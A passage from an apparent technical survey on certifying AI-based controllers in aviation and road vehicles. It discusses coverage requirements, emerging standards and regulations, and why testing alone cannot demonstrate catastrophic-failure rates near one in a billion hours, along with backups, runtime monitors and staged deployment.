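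*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) distinguishes two coverage requirements. Data are complete if they span every combination of conditions, and representative if those combinations occur as often as in operation. These requirements conflict. If dense fog occurs on one flight in 10,000, a representative set of 10,000 flights contains about one foggy flight, while a complete set needs fog with every kind of runway, light and traffic. Testers can satisfy both requirements by keeping separate sets or weighting the cases, but the article reports that no comprehensive process for doing so exists yet.

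Issue 02 covers systems that assist people or work with them. EASA (2026) took comments until 12 August on a proposed Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", where the human operator may be absent. The rule proposal would turn part of this guidance into detailed specifications, partly in response to the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reports a three-month consultation and a second proposal planned for 2026, covering particular areas of aviation. By the end of May, the second proposal had not appeared in EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)*.

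SAE International and the European body EUROCAE are jointly writing the aviation standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The committee had aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. According to *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), regulators are expected to accept the standard as a way to comply with the coming rules.

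The draft deals with unknown hazards mainly by restricting what a model may do. According to slides on the seventh draft, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue covers only supervised models that stop learning before they enter service. It excludes any component above assurance level C, the middle of aviation's five levels, and therefore any model whose failure could directly cause a crash. It also excludes information security, and a report on reinforcement learning is not due until June 2027. Many of the controllers in the studies of trained opponents, including ANYmal's walking policy, would therefore fall outside the first issue.

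ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, addresses hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a working camera mistaking a painted marking for a centreline. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Adversarial tests help developers discover unknown scenarios but can't show how many remain. Ordinary driving can give an idea. Suppose a fleet drives 100,000 hours and engineers sort its hazardous events into types, 20 of which have occurred exactly once. By the standard Good-Turing estimate, the fleet will meet a new type about once every 100,000/20 = 5,000 hours. The estimate fails if the hours come from deliberately difficult tests, or if the fleet then moves to another city.

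Sahu and Carlan criticise ISO 21448 for requiring data that approximate the real world without giving practical guidance on collecting them. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) explains that the standard also stresses that the car should detect when it has left its operating domain, where the tests no longer apply, and fall back to safe behaviour.

ISO/PAS 8800 supplements it with AI-specific requirements and calls for an assurance argument much like the one AMLAS produces. A PAS is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue with less agreement than a full standard needs. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) still describes ISO/PAS 8800 as an emerging standard.

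UN Regulation 157 is binding in countries that apply it, and it covers lane-keeping systems whether or not they are learned. It has an unusually exact oracle for cut-ins. If another car cuts in at a steady speed, v metres per second slower than the tested car, the tested car must avoid a collision whenever the time left before impact exceeds

v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

The rule allows 0.35 seconds to react, followed by braking at 6 m/s². If the other car is 10 m/s slower, the time-to-collision limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 m. The sideways movement must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. The rule therefore excludes crashes that no car could avoid, but it tests only one kind of manoeuvre.

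The UN's forum for vehicle rules scheduled a vote for June 2026 on a broader regulation for automated driving systems. The draft relies on a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, track and road tests, and monitoring in service. If adopted then, the regulation would take effect in early 2027.

### One failure in a billion hours

None of these documents lets a developer prove safety by testing alone. For the most critical systems, one reason is that the testing would take too long. Aviation regulators want any failure that would be catastrophic for a large aircraft to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this takes 3 billion hours without such a failure, or 342,000 years of flying for one aircraft. The world's jets together fly more than 75 million hours a year, according to Sydney Katz and colleagues, so they would need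 about 40 years. A single failure would raise the requirement to 4.7 billion hours, or 63 years for the whole fleet, and any significant change to the software would restart the count.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also showed that running many copies in parallel doesn't make the method practical, because it would require too many copies.

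Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached the same conclusion by another route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They asked what a rational observer should believe after seeing a system run for t₀ hours without failure. Suppose the observer starts with no idea of the failure rate λ and treats all values as equally likely. The chance of no failure in the next t hours is then

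∫ e^(−λ(t₀ + t)) dλ / ∫ e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 100,000 hours without failure, the system has an even chance of surviving another 100,000 hours, and about one chance in 10,000 of surviving a billion.

A thousand computers, each simulating flight a thousand times faster than real time, would cover 3 billion hours in about four months. But nobody has enough real data to check that a simulator gives such rare events the right probabilities, and importance sampling relies on the same probabilities.

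### Evidence from outside the tests

Aviation already certifies software for catastrophic functions without measuring its failure rate. Developers supply evidence about how they built it: written requirements, reviews, and code that an inspector can trace back to each requirement. This evidence can make testing count for more. Suppose it justifies a 99% probability, before any testing, that the software contains no fault that could cause a catastrophe. If θ is that probability, then after t hours without failure the expected failure rate is at most about

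(1 − θ) / (θ · e · t), where e ≈ 2.718

The worst case is a fault with a rate of 1/t, since a more frequent fault would probably have appeared already and a rarer one would do less harm. With θ = 0.99, the bound falls to one in a billion after 3.7 million hours, which 1,000 aircraft flying ten hours a day could log in a year. With θ = 0.90, it takes 41 million hours.

Littlewood and Strigini accepted this reasoning but pointed out that it depends on a prior belief that must already be very strong. Such a belief is harder to justify for learned controllers because, as SAE International and EUROCAE note, people can't directly understand a model's design or trace its low-level details back to what the model is supposed to do. Proofs can supply some of the missing confidence, but only about the properties proved. Most of the proofs attempted for the ACAS Xu networks succeeded, but a compressed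 early prototype still turned out to be unsafe as a whole.

A more promising reply is to add a backup so that the controller itself can be less reliable. Suppose a learned controller fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours and a simple backup fails to rescue it one time in 10,000. If these failures are independent, both happen together once in a billion hours. Testers can feasibly check the controller's rate with 300,000 failure-free hours and the backup's with 30,000 successful rescues. Aircraft collision avoidance is a backup of this kind, the last layer after flight planning and air traffic control. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that TCAS reduces the risk of a mid-air collision about eightfold when one of the two aircraft carries it.

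The weak point is the assumption that the controller and its backup fail independently. If the controller fails once per 100,000 hours, and fog causes 1% of those failures and also blinds the backup, the two fail together about once in 10 million hours, which is 100 times too often. To rule this out by observation, testers would need to see the backup succeed in about 30,000 real controller failures, which would take 3 billion hours to collect. Butler and Finelli raised this problem for systems that run several versions of the same program, and nobody has a statistical way around it. Engineers can make shared failures less likely by giving the backup a different sensor and a conventional program simple enough to inspect. An adversarial search can also produce thousands of controller failures for testing the backup, though not in the proportions that would occur in service.

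Sahu and Carlan recommend runtime monitors, which work like the shield tested on simulated walking robots, because every test set leaves most possible inputs untested. They suggest measuring the remaining risk by the inputs that pass the monitor but still cause a failure. TaxiNet's monitor caught 99.2% of unsafe images in the evening. A monitor that caught the same share of dangerous situations would reduce the failure rate 125-fold, so a controller with a target of one failure in a billion hours would still have to fail less than once in 8 million hours on its own. Monitors that look for unfamiliar inputs also miss failures on familiar ones. For example, the Waymo cars that set off too early behind school buses could have done so even when the bus looked ordinary.

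Developers can also release a system in stages, starting with a few machines in easy conditions. This limits the number of machines exposed when the first failure occurs. With ten cars on the road, engineers may be able to find the cause before the failure happens again, whereas in a fleet of 10,000 it could recur the same day. Staging doesn't by itself make a first failure less likely. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a system with 1,000 failure-free hours has one chance in 1,000 of reaching a million, and dividing the remaining hours into stages doesn't change this, because the chances for the stages multiply to the same figure.

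The case for gathering safety evidence in service is stronger for cars than for airliners. Assuming an average speed of 25 miles per hour, the US traffic death rate in 2013 was about one death per 3.7 million hours of driving. Matching human drivers is therefore about 270 times less demanding than meeting the airliner target of one failure in a billion hours. Large fleets can drive enough hours to gather evidence about the human rate, but passengers and pedestrians bear the risk while they do.

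The aviation committee's limit to level C introduces neural networks first in functions whose failures would be serious but not catastrophic. Regulators' usual target for such failures is less than one in 100,000 flight hours. In ten months, a hundred aircraft flying ten hours a day could accumulate the 300,000 failure-free hours needed to support that rate. Those hours would be much weaker evidence for a function whose failure would be catastrophic, because the target is 10,000 times stricter, even if both functions used the same kind of network.
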